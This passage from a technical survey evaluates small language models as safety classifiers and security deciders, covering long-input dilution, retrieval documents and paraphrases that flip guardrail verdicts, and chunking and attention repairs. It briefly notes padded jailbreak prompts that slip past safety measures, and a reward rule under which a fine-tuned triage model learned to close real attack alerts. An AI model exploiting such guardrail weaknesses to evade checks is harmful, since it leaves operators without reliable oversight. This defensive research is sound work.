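| 256 words | 21.8 (4) | 14.2 (1) | 14.2 (1) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8 (16) | 20.8 (4) | 16.6 (2) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3 (64) | 27.8 (16) | 22.2 (8) |
| 16,384 words | 64.2 (256) | 39.1 (64) | 29.7 (32) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5 (512) | 45.4 (128) | 34.9 (64) |

The measured false-alarm rates at 64 chunks are 35% to 44%, well below the near-certainty expected from 64 independent chunks at 14% each. The rates are lower because the 14% applies only to the benchmark's safe passages, many of which look harmful on purpose, and each input contains just one of them. The other chunks are filler that had already passed a screening by classifiers. The increase from 14% to 35% still implies that the six models flagged roughly 0.4% of the filler chunks. Nobody screens ordinary emails in advance, so a filter that reads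 them in chunks may well raise false alarms more often than the table shows.

Chunking would work less well in a mail filter than its F1 score suggests, because 58% of the benchmark's inputs are unsafe. At 32,768 words, the six classifiers caught about 29% of the harmful passages without chunking and raised false alarms on 16% of safe inputs. With 512-word chunks, they caught roughly 80%, a figure inferred from the F1 score and the false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 long messages of which 10 are harmful, classifiers using these chunks would catch 8 of the harmful ones and flag about 350 harmless ones.

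Larger chunks cause fewer false alarms but more dilution, so the best size depends on the input. The researchers therefore made a table for choosing a chunk size, or no chunking at all, based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The classifier first reads the whole input, then reads it in chunks only if it found nothing. Averaged over five test sets, this raised the score of the six classifiers from 61.8 to 83.6. A single fixed chunk size reached 82.2, so an operator can skip the table and lose only 1.4 points.

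The gain came mostly from classifiers that had performed poorly without chunking. The two NemotronGuard models improved by 40 points and Llama Guard 3 by 26, while PolyGuard didn't improve. For the longest inputs, reading the full text and then reading it again in chunks took 2.9 times as many tokens as the full reading alone.

Padding can also be deliberate. On two sets of long prompts that people wrote to get past safety measures, chunking raised mean unsafe recall from 74% to 100% on one and from 65% to 81% on the other. Neither set contains safe inputs, so these results don't measure how many false alarms chunking would add.

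Chunking can also miss harm that is spread across a document, which the benchmark hardly tests because each of its harmful passages is self-contained. In a real email, the harm may lie in the combination of a claim on the first page and a reply address on the last. A classifier that sees each chunk alone can't detect this when no single chunk contains both.

A chunk boundary can split even a short passage. If chunks of $W$ words don't overlap and the passage starts at a random point, a boundary splits a passage of $n$ words with probability $(n-1)/W$. For a 100-word passage and 256-word chunks, the probability is 39%. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by at least 99 words guarantees that one of them contains the whole passage, but it requires about 60% more chunks, which takes more compute and creates more chances for a false alarm. A filter could also run the classifier on both the whole message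 and the chunks, or summarise what each chunk claims and judge the claims together.

### Sharpening attention

The other repair in *LongGuard* changes the attention calculation itself. The paper identifies heads that consistently give a token of the harmful passage more attention than a token of the filler, at every input length. Such heads are rare and lie mostly in the middle and later layers. In the six classifiers, 5% of the heads supplied 28% to 52% of the attention the harmful passage received.

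Most of these heads were already there before safety training. The researchers found a similar ranking of heads in each classifier and the general model it came from, but the classifier concentrated more of its attention to harmful text in the top-ranked heads. Safety training seems to strengthen an existing ability to pick out relevant text.

Attention-head sharpening divides the scores in these heads by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax:

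$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / (\tau\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / (\tau\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting $\tau = 0.5$ changes the shares of attention from 67%, 24% and 9% to 87%, 12% and 2%. If a head already scores harmful text higher than other text, a lower temperature increases the harmful text's share without anyone marking where it is.

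The table compares the two repairs on the three test sets that contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Two of these sets consist of chatbot responses with harmless text added. Each cell gives the mean F1 followed by the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

| Test set | No repair | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 64.9, 16.9 | 82.0, 29.4 | 76.4, 21.9 |
| Long responses, Qwen3Guard test | 51.8, 26.3 | 78.5, 31.5 | 71.4, 20.4 |
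| Long responses, ReasoningShield test | 53.6, 24.9 | 76.0, 23.7 | 68.8, 15.8 |

Sharpening helps less than chunking but flags fewer harmless inputs, and it lowered the false-alarm rate on the two response sets. It used at most about 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading. At the longest inputs, it recovered only a minor part of the loss. Its best setting reached an F1 of 56 at 32,768 words, compared with 40 without repair and 78 with chunking. Sharpening requires changing the model's internal calculation, so it works only with open weights and serving software that allows the change. Chunking is the practical choice for most organisations.

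### Harmless documents beside the question

Added text can change a classifier's verdict well before the input becomes long. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how these added documents affect three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as classifiers, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

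Each classifier labeled 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks twice, once with the question alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages added. The passages are harmless, so the label should stay the same. On average, it changed for 10.9% of the questions, ranging from 3% to 24% across classifiers. In 72% of these changes, the classifier was right without the passages and wrong with them.

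Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. The documents changed about 24% of its verdicts, 90% of them for the worse, which raised the share of harmful questions it missed by about 19 percentage points.

Adding documents also changed classifiers' verdicts on chatbot responses. She et al. kept each response fixed and added documents only to the question shown with it. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 15% for GPT-oss-20B. The responses had no reference labels, so the researchers checked 30 changed verdicts per model by hand and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong. GPT-oss-20B was the least stable model at judging responses but the second most stable at judging questions, so an operator has to test a classifier on the task it will be used for.

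A single document caused most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B judging responses, the flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. She and colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main cause. They may be right, but the result is weaker evidence against dilution than it seems, because most of the dilution happens with the first document. Each document has at least 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, so a 15-word question makes up at most about 8% of the input with one document and 2% with five. For Llama Guard 4, more documents clearly did more harm. The share of its flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

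Replacing the related documents with random ones changed the flip rates only modestly, raising them for some models and lowering them for others. A second search method found documents that caused somewhat fewer flips, but the general pattern stayed the same.

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that look suspicious, and adding the documents changed about 14% of the verdicts. This time only a third of the changes were for the worse. Encyclopaedia text apparently makes a "safe" verdict more likely whatever the question is, which corrects false alarms on harmless questions but also makes classifiers miss harmful ones. The longest inputs in *LongGuard* show the same tendency. Most classifiers with readable outputs labelled more safe inputs correctly than before but missed most of the unsafe ones.

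Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to ignore retrieved documents solved the problem. With longer reasoning, GPT-oss-120B's flip rate fell by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses, and GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate on responses for all five models and on questions for three. However, for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions went from right to wrong.

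Changing the software around the classifier is more promising than changing its instructions. A program that adds documents to a user's question starts with the two as separate texts, so it can send them to the classifier in separate calls. A mail filter can similarly separate a new message from the replies quoted beneath it.

### The same meaning in other words

Classifiers also change their verdicts when only the wording differs. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one classifier gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 out of 1. It gave another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

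They tested small and large versions of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A small language model paraphrased each chatbot response several times, then removed the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. The flip rate here is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, so it rises with the number of paraphrases, just as the spread in accuracy rises with the number of formats.

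Pinneri and Louizos grouped the responses by the classifier's original safety score. The table gives the flip rates in percent.

| Classifier | Clearly unsafe (score up to 0.25) | Uncertain | Clearly safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
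| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Uncertain responses flipped often, as expected, since a small change in score is enough to flip them. The difference between the outer columns is more important. Confident "safe" verdicts almost never changed, while confident "unsafe" verdicts changed for between a third and three-quarters of the responses. These flips are dangerous in a filter because it would let through responses it had confidently classified as unsafe.

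The exact rates are doubtful, partly because the groups of clearly unsafe responses may be very small. Percentages such as 75.0 and 35.7 match 3 out of 4 and 5 out of 14. The paraphrases also don't reliably preserve meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted were very similar according to human raters. Keeping only the model's most confident decisions raised precision above 90%, but it then recognised fewer than 7% of the true matches. One published pair turns "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country". Most readers would notice a difference, so a classifier that scores the second sentence as less safe isn't necessarily wrong.

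The remedy of Pinneri and Louizos is to train the classifier to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. For each group of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they choose a common target $\hat{p}$ and minimise the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This needs no human labels, but the results depend heavily on the target. Using the average score as the target made the classifiers very consistent by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos chose a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, near the main group. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th. When the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, slightly on the unsafe side of the middle.

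With this target, the flip rate averaged over the three groups fell in all six classifiers. It fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 50.9% to 18.2% for the 1-billion-parameter version, and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B. Accuracy on the benchmark rose by one to three points in five models and stayed about the same in the sixth. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest flip rate, 6.5%, but its accuracy was only 49%, so its consistent verdicts were often wrong. The training used LoRA, which did little for robustness to punctuation and spacing in the studies described earlier, perhaps because a model can learn more from a paraphrase than from a moved separator.

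The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips from a clearly unsafe verdict became rarer in all six models, though 17% to 37% of those verdicts still flipped. Flips from a clearly safe verdict became more common in three models, including Granite Guardian 8B, where they rose from 19% to 27%.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a classifier's confidence, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among uncertain responses from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling moves scores closer to or further from 0.5 but never across it, so every response and every paraphrase keeps its label. It changes only which responses count as uncertain. It therefore doesn't help an operator who wants fewer flips, although better-adjusted scores are useful for deciding which messages a person should review.

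### Prompts mistaken for responses

A classifier that judges a chatbot's response is usually given the user's prompt as well. It needs the prompt to interpret an answer like "Yes, that would work", but a proper refusal of a harmful prompt should still count as safe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured how often the content of the prompt changed the verdict on the response. For WildGuard and several other classifiers, it did so in about 30% of cases. Models with separate templates for judging prompts and judging responses largely avoided this, so developers can fix part of the problem with a template.

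Lek and colleagues propose a different kind of classifier, LLaDA-Guard, for which the figure was 6%. Ordinary safety classifiers read the text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard is given each label in turn and predicts the text. It derives from an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. To judge a response $x$ to a prompt $c$, it hides 15% of the response's tokens, estimates how probable the hidden tokens are if the response is unsafe and if it is safe, and takes the difference:

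$$s = \log p(x \mid c, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid c, \text{safe})$$

A positive score means the "unsafe" label explains the response better than the "safe" label does. Only the response's tokens count towards the score, with the prompt used as context. Every token in the response can contribute, whereas an ordinary classifier can learn to rely on one alarming phrase.

LLaDA-Guard also seems less sensitive to where harmful text appears in a prompt. Lek and colleagues moved a harmful phrase through a prompt while adding harmless filler. Several ordinary classifiers did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best result wherever the phrase was.

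LLaDA-Guard, which uses the new method, has the highest mean F1 over six benchmarks, but its lead over WildGuard, 84.91 to 84.83, is too small to matter. The classifiers differed more on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard accepted 88% of these, WildGuard 77% and Llama Guard 3 95%. LLaDA-Guard was also the best calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were the closest to its actual accuracy. However, it needs six calculations per verdict, where an ordinary classifier needs one, because it hides three random selections of tokens under each of the two labels.

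The same attempt to leak protected data can appear as a direct request, as part of a long conversation or as a step in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *UNIGUARD* that a very small classifier can perform badly on a form it wasn't trained on. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, as the log of one agent and as the log of several agents working together. They then trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to treat all forms of a case alike.

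On three benchmarks of agent logs and custom safety rules, F1 rose by 57, 61 and 18 points, while results on ordinary prompts and responses stayed about the same. A gain of 61 points is possible only if the model scored below 40 before the new training, so the gains reflect the original model's weakness as much as the training itself. They also show that 1,000 training cases can be enough to fix a small model when the problem is an unfamiliar form of input.

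### Classifiers that compare examples

Some classifiers need no safety training. kNNGuard (Abdelfattah et al., 2026) stores 50 examples of allowed inputs and 50 of forbidden ones. For a new input, it runs a general language model, records the model's internal state at the last token in nine layers, and finds the 13 stored examples with the most similar states in each layer. If most of these are forbidden examples, the input gets a high risk score. In parallel, a much smaller model, MiniLM, turns the text into a list of numbers, which kNNGuard compares with the lists for the stored examples.

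Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the method on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens with two current small models, Qwen3.5-4B and the 4.5-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The two tasks were detecting harmful content and detecting answers that a given document doesn't support. He measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results using only the language model's internal states.

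| Task and model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content, Gemma 4 | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported answers, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers, Gemma 4 | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

Above 1,000 tokens, a length that all the models in this report accept easily, both were close to guessing.

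The classifier did poorly on long harmful inputs because its stored examples were all short. The internal state at the last token changes with the length of the text before it, so a long input resembled none of these examples closely. Dilution can't be the main reason, because the long harmful inputs in this dataset are harmful throughout. MiniLM recognised them about equally well from their first, middle or last 256 tokens. Ronchetti added a second set of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, each longer than 512 tokens, and used it for every input above 256 tokens. This raised the average AUROC on long inputs from 0.554 to 0.722 without adding computation at run time or affecting short inputs.

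He improved this to 0.828 by reading the internal state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest risk scores. This rule is milder than the one in chunked detection, because one misjudged section is no longer enough to flag the whole text. Taking only the highest score gave 0.815. With the length-matched examples, MiniLM did better still on these inputs, reaching 0.894 alone and 0.886 combined with the language model's internal states.

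The repairs did much less for unsupported answers. With length-matched examples, the average on long inputs rose only from 0.556 to 0.607, and reading at every 256th token brought it back down to 0.562. In these inputs the answer comes after the document, so the earlier readings came before the answer to be checked. On medium inputs, separate sets of examples for short and long texts made the results worse, while one mixed set raised them from 0.710 to 0.853.

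MiniLM reads only the first 256 tokens, about 200 words, and ignores the rest without an error message. In the test of unsupported answers, the question and answer lay entirely beyond that point in every long input and in more than 60% of the medium ones. The cutoff didn't hurt detection when the content was harmful throughout, but an email usually isn't. Before using any very small detector, an operator needs to check its documented input limit and split longer messages into overlapping pieces that fit.

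## Alert triage, phishing detection and access decisions

Safety classifiers mostly judge text that people wrote for other people or for a chatbot. In other security roles, a model reads log lines, page markup, source code or access policies. The table describes four of these roles. Its last column is an inference from the general results on small models, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

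| Role | Input | Verdict | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | An alert, log lines, facts about accounts and devices | Close, or send to an analyst | An attack continues unnoticed | Analysts' time | Long, repetitive logs dilute the decisive line |
| Phishing detection | A page's address and markup | Phishing or benign | Stolen passwords | A blocked legitimate site | Unreadable answers, cut-off pages |
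| Vulnerability detection | A function or file of source code | Vulnerable or safe | A flaw reaches users | Developers' time | Long files hide the flaw |
| Access decisions | A policy, a request, evidence of permission | Allow or deny | Lost money, leaked data | Blocked work | Rules need several steps and may conflict |

### Alert triage

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Its software raises more alerts than analysts can read, and most are false. Investigating a false alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but wrongly closing a real one can leave an intruder in place for months. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

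In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models on alert triage in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. Conventional software reduced about 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events, along with facts about the accounts and devices involved. It returned a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

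Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and its stronger Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but they also closed many alerts about real attacks. Of the 39 attacks that the software had detected, Flash-Lite removed 17 from the analysts' queue and Gemini 4 removed 12.

Canale then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on 1,208 labelled alerts. When the test contained only attack types from the training data, the fine-tuned model wrongly closed 27% of the attack alerts, compared with 45% for Flash-Lite.

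When Canale repeated the training without ten of the attack types, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about those types, compared with 11% of alerts about the types it had trained on. A second pass through the same training data lowered these figures to 13% and 2%, and the model still closed 89% of the false alarms.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at unfamiliar attacks. Canale used GRPO, a method in which the model answers each prompt several times and learns from the scores of its answers. In all six runs, the model wrongly closed more alerts about the missing attack types than before, between 43% and 86%. The scoring rule may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was a false alarm and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it to an analyst earned half a point for an attack and nothing for a false alarm. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack,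 the expected scores are

$$\text{close: } 1 - 2p \qquad \text{review: } 0.5p$$

Closing therefore scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.4, so a model that followed this rule would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale couldn't test this explanation directly, because every fine-tuned model stated a confidence of 0.9, the number in its training examples, in every answer. The constant confidence also disabled a safeguard that let only confident answers close an alert.

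In Canale's final design, conventional rules send severe and high-risk alerts straight to an analyst, and the model decides only the rest. The table gives averages over three simulated two-day runs with 209 attacks in total. The conventional software detected 127 of these, and the outcome for 25 depended on the model.

| Final stage | Attacks found | False alarms per day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
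| No language model | 60.7% | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 60.7% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one training pass | 53.5% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass and GRPO | 58.8% | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes | 60.7% | 10.2 | 0 |

No model helped the conventional software find more attacks, so the models' only contribution was to remove false alarms. The small model with two training passes removed fewer false alarms than Gemini 4 but also lost no attacks. Luck may have helped, since there were only 25 attacks and Gemini 4 lost four in three new runs.

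Conventional rules are also worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks. The design with Gemini 4 found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had in mind when tuning the rules, but 17% of other attacks. All these figures come from a simulation with unusually complete logs. On real login records from an outside dataset, Canale's pipelines found the test intruders within the permitted number of false alarms only once.

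Without fine-tuning, a cheap model may instead flag too many harmless alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes a test with 35 network alerts, five of them attacks. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model of undisclosed size, each detected four of the attacks. GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alarms, but GPT-4o-mini dismissed only 14.

Careful triage can also involve a lot of reading. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, a system that gathers evidence with software tools before it decides. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks in a set of 1,247 alerts, compared with 40.4% for the strongest of five earlier approaches. It used about 34,000 tokens and cost $0.11 per alert. A small model that had to hold all that text in one context would be working at a length where four of the six small models in Roig's document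 tests got fewer than half the questions right.

### Long logs and security knowledge

None of these studies varied the layout of the alert or the length of the logs for a small model. The closest evidence comes from *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. *CyberSOCEval* includes 609 multiple-choice questions about logs of malicious programs' behaviour in an isolated environment. Models from five large developers answered 23% to 34% of these questions entirely correctly, while random guessing would score less than 5%.

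The logs often came close to 128,000 tokens. When Deason and colleagues kept only the most important fields, no model's score changed significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that surrounding text dilutes a decisive passage. Each question told the model what to look for, and the shortened logs lost some useful details, which may have cancelled out the benefit of having less text. The result suggests that a triager can work from a few well-chosen fields.

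Small models may react differently to long logs. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware questions because their prompts reached 128,000 tokens, or about 32,000 after shortening, and its models had trained on inputs of at most 8,000 tokens. Deason and colleagues didn't test Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, one of the best-known small security models.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes how Cisco built that model by training Llama 3.1 8B further on security texts. A later version that reasons before answering scored 75.3% at matching vulnerabilities to their underlying weaknesses, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.2% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.4%, while the original Llama 3.1 8B was 22 points behind the reasoning version. These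 are Cisco's own measurements, and the questions test security knowledge rather than the ability to find one suspicious event in thousands of log lines.

### Phishing pages

Phishing detection means identifying web pages that imitate legitimate sites to steal data. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, by giving them each page's address and HTML markup. The models had to reply in JSON with a yes-or-no verdict, a risk score from 0 to 10 and a short reason, using at most 1,000 tokens.

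Six models were excluded because they too often failed to produce readable JSON. Over five attempts per page, Gemma 3 4B produced readable JSON every time on 78 of 80 pages, while the larger Qwen3 30B did so on only 2, so size wasn't the main problem. Four of the six were reasoning models, and some models wrote so much before the JSON that they reached the token limit.

The remaining nine models classified 1,000 pages, half of them phishing. Goldenits and colleagues first cut each page to at most 5% of its HTML, prioritizing links, images and descriptive tags. The table shows seven of the nine models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

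| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 95% | 17% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85% | 91% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84% | 88% | about 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 95% | 34% |
| Dolphin 3 8B | 73% | 51% | 5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 98% | 86% |

Mistral Nemo performed almost as well as a model nearly six times its size. But at these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 pages were phishing, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 210 legitimate pages. Large models can also wrongly flag a large share of legitimate content. In *MultiPhishGuard* (2025), a single GPT-4o model caught 99.4% of phishing emails but flagged 20.5% of legitimate ones.

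The false-alarm rate also depends on which part of the reply the software uses. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate is 34% when the software uses the yes-or-no verdict. Goldenits and colleagues also tried counting every risk score of 5 or more as phishing, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. This raised the rate to 62% on the same replies.

One study tested 40 pages at 5% and 50% of their original HTML length and concluded that the difference mattered little. It attributes most of the changed results to JSON that was readable in one version but not in the other. That can't explain the changes in Gemma 3 12B's results, because the model produced readable JSON every time and still changed its verdict on 11 of the 40 pages.

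All nine models flagged pages more often when they saw more HTML. The share of phishing verdicts rose from 48% to 65% for Gemma 3 12B and from 36% to 71% for Phi-3 14B. Only half the pages were phishing, so many of the flags on the longer versions must have been false alarms. By contrast, safety classifiers answered "safe" more often when given more harmless text. The difference may be because the phishing prompt lists warning signs, and a longer page has more places to find one.

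*PhreshPhish* (2025) removes HTML from the centre of a page that is still too long after simplification, so a deceptive link in the middle may never reach the model. None of these phishing studies varied only the prompt's layout. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares 11 models under ten system-prompt strategies for phishing emails, but the strategies differ in more than layout.

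### Vulnerable code

Small models without fine-tuning are poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities in source code. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), four open models, the smallest with 16 billion parameters, all had F1 scores below 5.5% on a realistic test. They distinguished vulnerable functions from their repaired versions in fewer than 6% of pairs. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped one model and hurt the other three.

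Models err in different directions. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), a prompted Llama model labelled most code as vulnerable. Solved examples mainly helped it recognise safe code, raising its F1 for that class from 0.21 to 0.69 on one dataset. QwenCoder-14B had the opposite tendency on path traversal, a flaw that lets attackers reach files outside a permitted folder. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), 69% of its answers were unusable, and nearly all the rest were "safe".

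Conventional classifiers are strong competitors in this role. CodeBERT and UniXcoder, which have only about 125 million parameters, reached F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.77 on the demanding PrimeVul dataset in the same study as the Llama model. Fine-tuning small language models has produced more modest results. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from about 50% to about 60% for most of its models, though on different data.

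Several studies vary how much code the model receives. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) added unrelated functions to prompts that asked models to predict a function's output. Accuracy fell much more for smaller models than for larger ones. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), models more often missed flaws near the end of large files. Choosing a better input size raised recall by more than 37% on average.

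In contrast, *SoK* (2025) reports that detection is better in longer functions and that position has no effect. The two results are compatible, because a function of 90 lines is still short compared with a large file. A longer function may also give the model context it needs to recognise the flaw.

Truncating code can remove the flaw a model is meant to detect. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer, too short for many vulnerable functions. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) doubled UniXcoder's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, and the model's F1 rose from 84.7% to 94.2%.

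How code is represented also affects its length. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) compares source code with two tree-shaped descriptions of it. Many of the longer syntax trees, which spell out the code's grammatical structure, do not fit in the model's 4,096-token window.

### Access decisions

Approving a forbidden request can cause a financial loss or a data leak. Refusing a permitted one blocks legitimate work. Jing, Chen and colleagues warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) that frustrated users may then switch the check off or grant broader permissions.

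One study tested models on 1,215 requests written for OpenFGA and Cedar, two policy engines. A policy engine is ordinary software that applies formal rules to decide whether to allow a request, so the engines' decisions served as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B got 69.4% right, compared with 63.1% for approving every request. It approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. It reasoned before answering and the 9-billion-parameter model did not, so size alone may not explain the gap. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the 20-billion-parameter classifier that handled long inputs best in *LongGuard*, got 84.2% right and wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

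One of the model's mistakes shows why access rules are difficult. Diana had submitted an expense report and asked to view it. Under the policy, submitters count as editors and editors as viewers, so she had permission, but the model refused. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted.

Jing and colleagues also varied the answer format, using 160 requests with permissions described in ordinary language. When the models had to list the policy's requirements, their findings and the evidence along with the decision, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the requests, and Qwen3.5-27B gave none for 48 to 50. The replies ended before the length limit, so the models failed to follow the format rather than running out of space.

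The researchers then kept the same prompt and added schema decoding, in which the serving software allows only tokens that fit a fixed structure. With this change, both models gave a usable decision for every request.

Counting only blocked requests would have hidden this failure, because an unusable answer also blocks the request. In a first run with Qwen3.5-9B, all 80 forbidden requests were blocked both with and without schema decoding. Without it, 58 of those 80 blocks came from unusable answers, and only 10 of the 80 permitted requests went through, compared with 71 with schema decoding. Usable answers were still not always correct. In later runs with schema decoding, the small model approved up to six forbidden requests.

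A second reviewer can also do more harm than good. On the policy-engine requests, adding GPT-OSS-SafeGuard after Qwen3.5-27B prevented the one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

The general results suggest that a rule in the middle of a long policy would lose some influence, but none of these tests varied the length of the policy. A policy engine is a better choice than any of the models for formal rules because it applies them exactly. A language model is more useful when the evidence is in ordinary language or the decision depends on a person's preferences.

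In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested state-of-the-art models on phone apps' requests for permissions such as location access. The models agreed with the majority of users on up to 86% of requests. When a model and a user disagreed, the user, on reflection, preferred the model's decision 49% of the time. Users often grant more access than is safe, so a model that closely follows their stated preferences can make less safe decisions.

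### Narrow training, fixed layouts and local data

Fine-tuning a small model for one role can take very little compute. In *OpenSOC-AI*, Garware and Zisad (2026) trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on 450 security log examples in under five minutes on a single older graphics card. *LLMAC* (2026) fine-tunes Mistral 7B to allow or deny requests under an organisation's own policies and to explain its decisions. An organisation's past alerts and decisions are useful training data, and they can stay in-house if the model runs locally.

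Security software also builds most of these prompts automatically, with the same fields in the same order, so an operator can choose one layout, train the model on it and keep using that layout. Judging from the general results, sensitivity to format should then matter mainly when someone changes the template or the serving software. The layout inside the fields will still vary, since a web page or a written justification can be formatted in any way.

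Whether a local model saves money depends on how much text it processes. Goldenits and colleagues estimate that buying a high-end graphics card becomes cheaper than paying for OpenAI's models after 160,000 to 900,000 pages, not counting electricity and maintenance. A 12-billion-parameter model can run on a cheaper card and would break even sooner. In Canale's design, conventional software left only about 80 alerts a day for the model. Gemini 4 cost about $2 for two days of triage, while reserving a graphics card for the small model cost about $190. At that volume, privacy is a stronger reason than cost to run the model locally.

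## Testing and configuring a small model for a security decision

Published scores come from other models, layouts and kinds of text, so an operator has to test a small model on the intended task. The test should vary the prompt format, the input length and the position of the decisive passage.

### The test matrix

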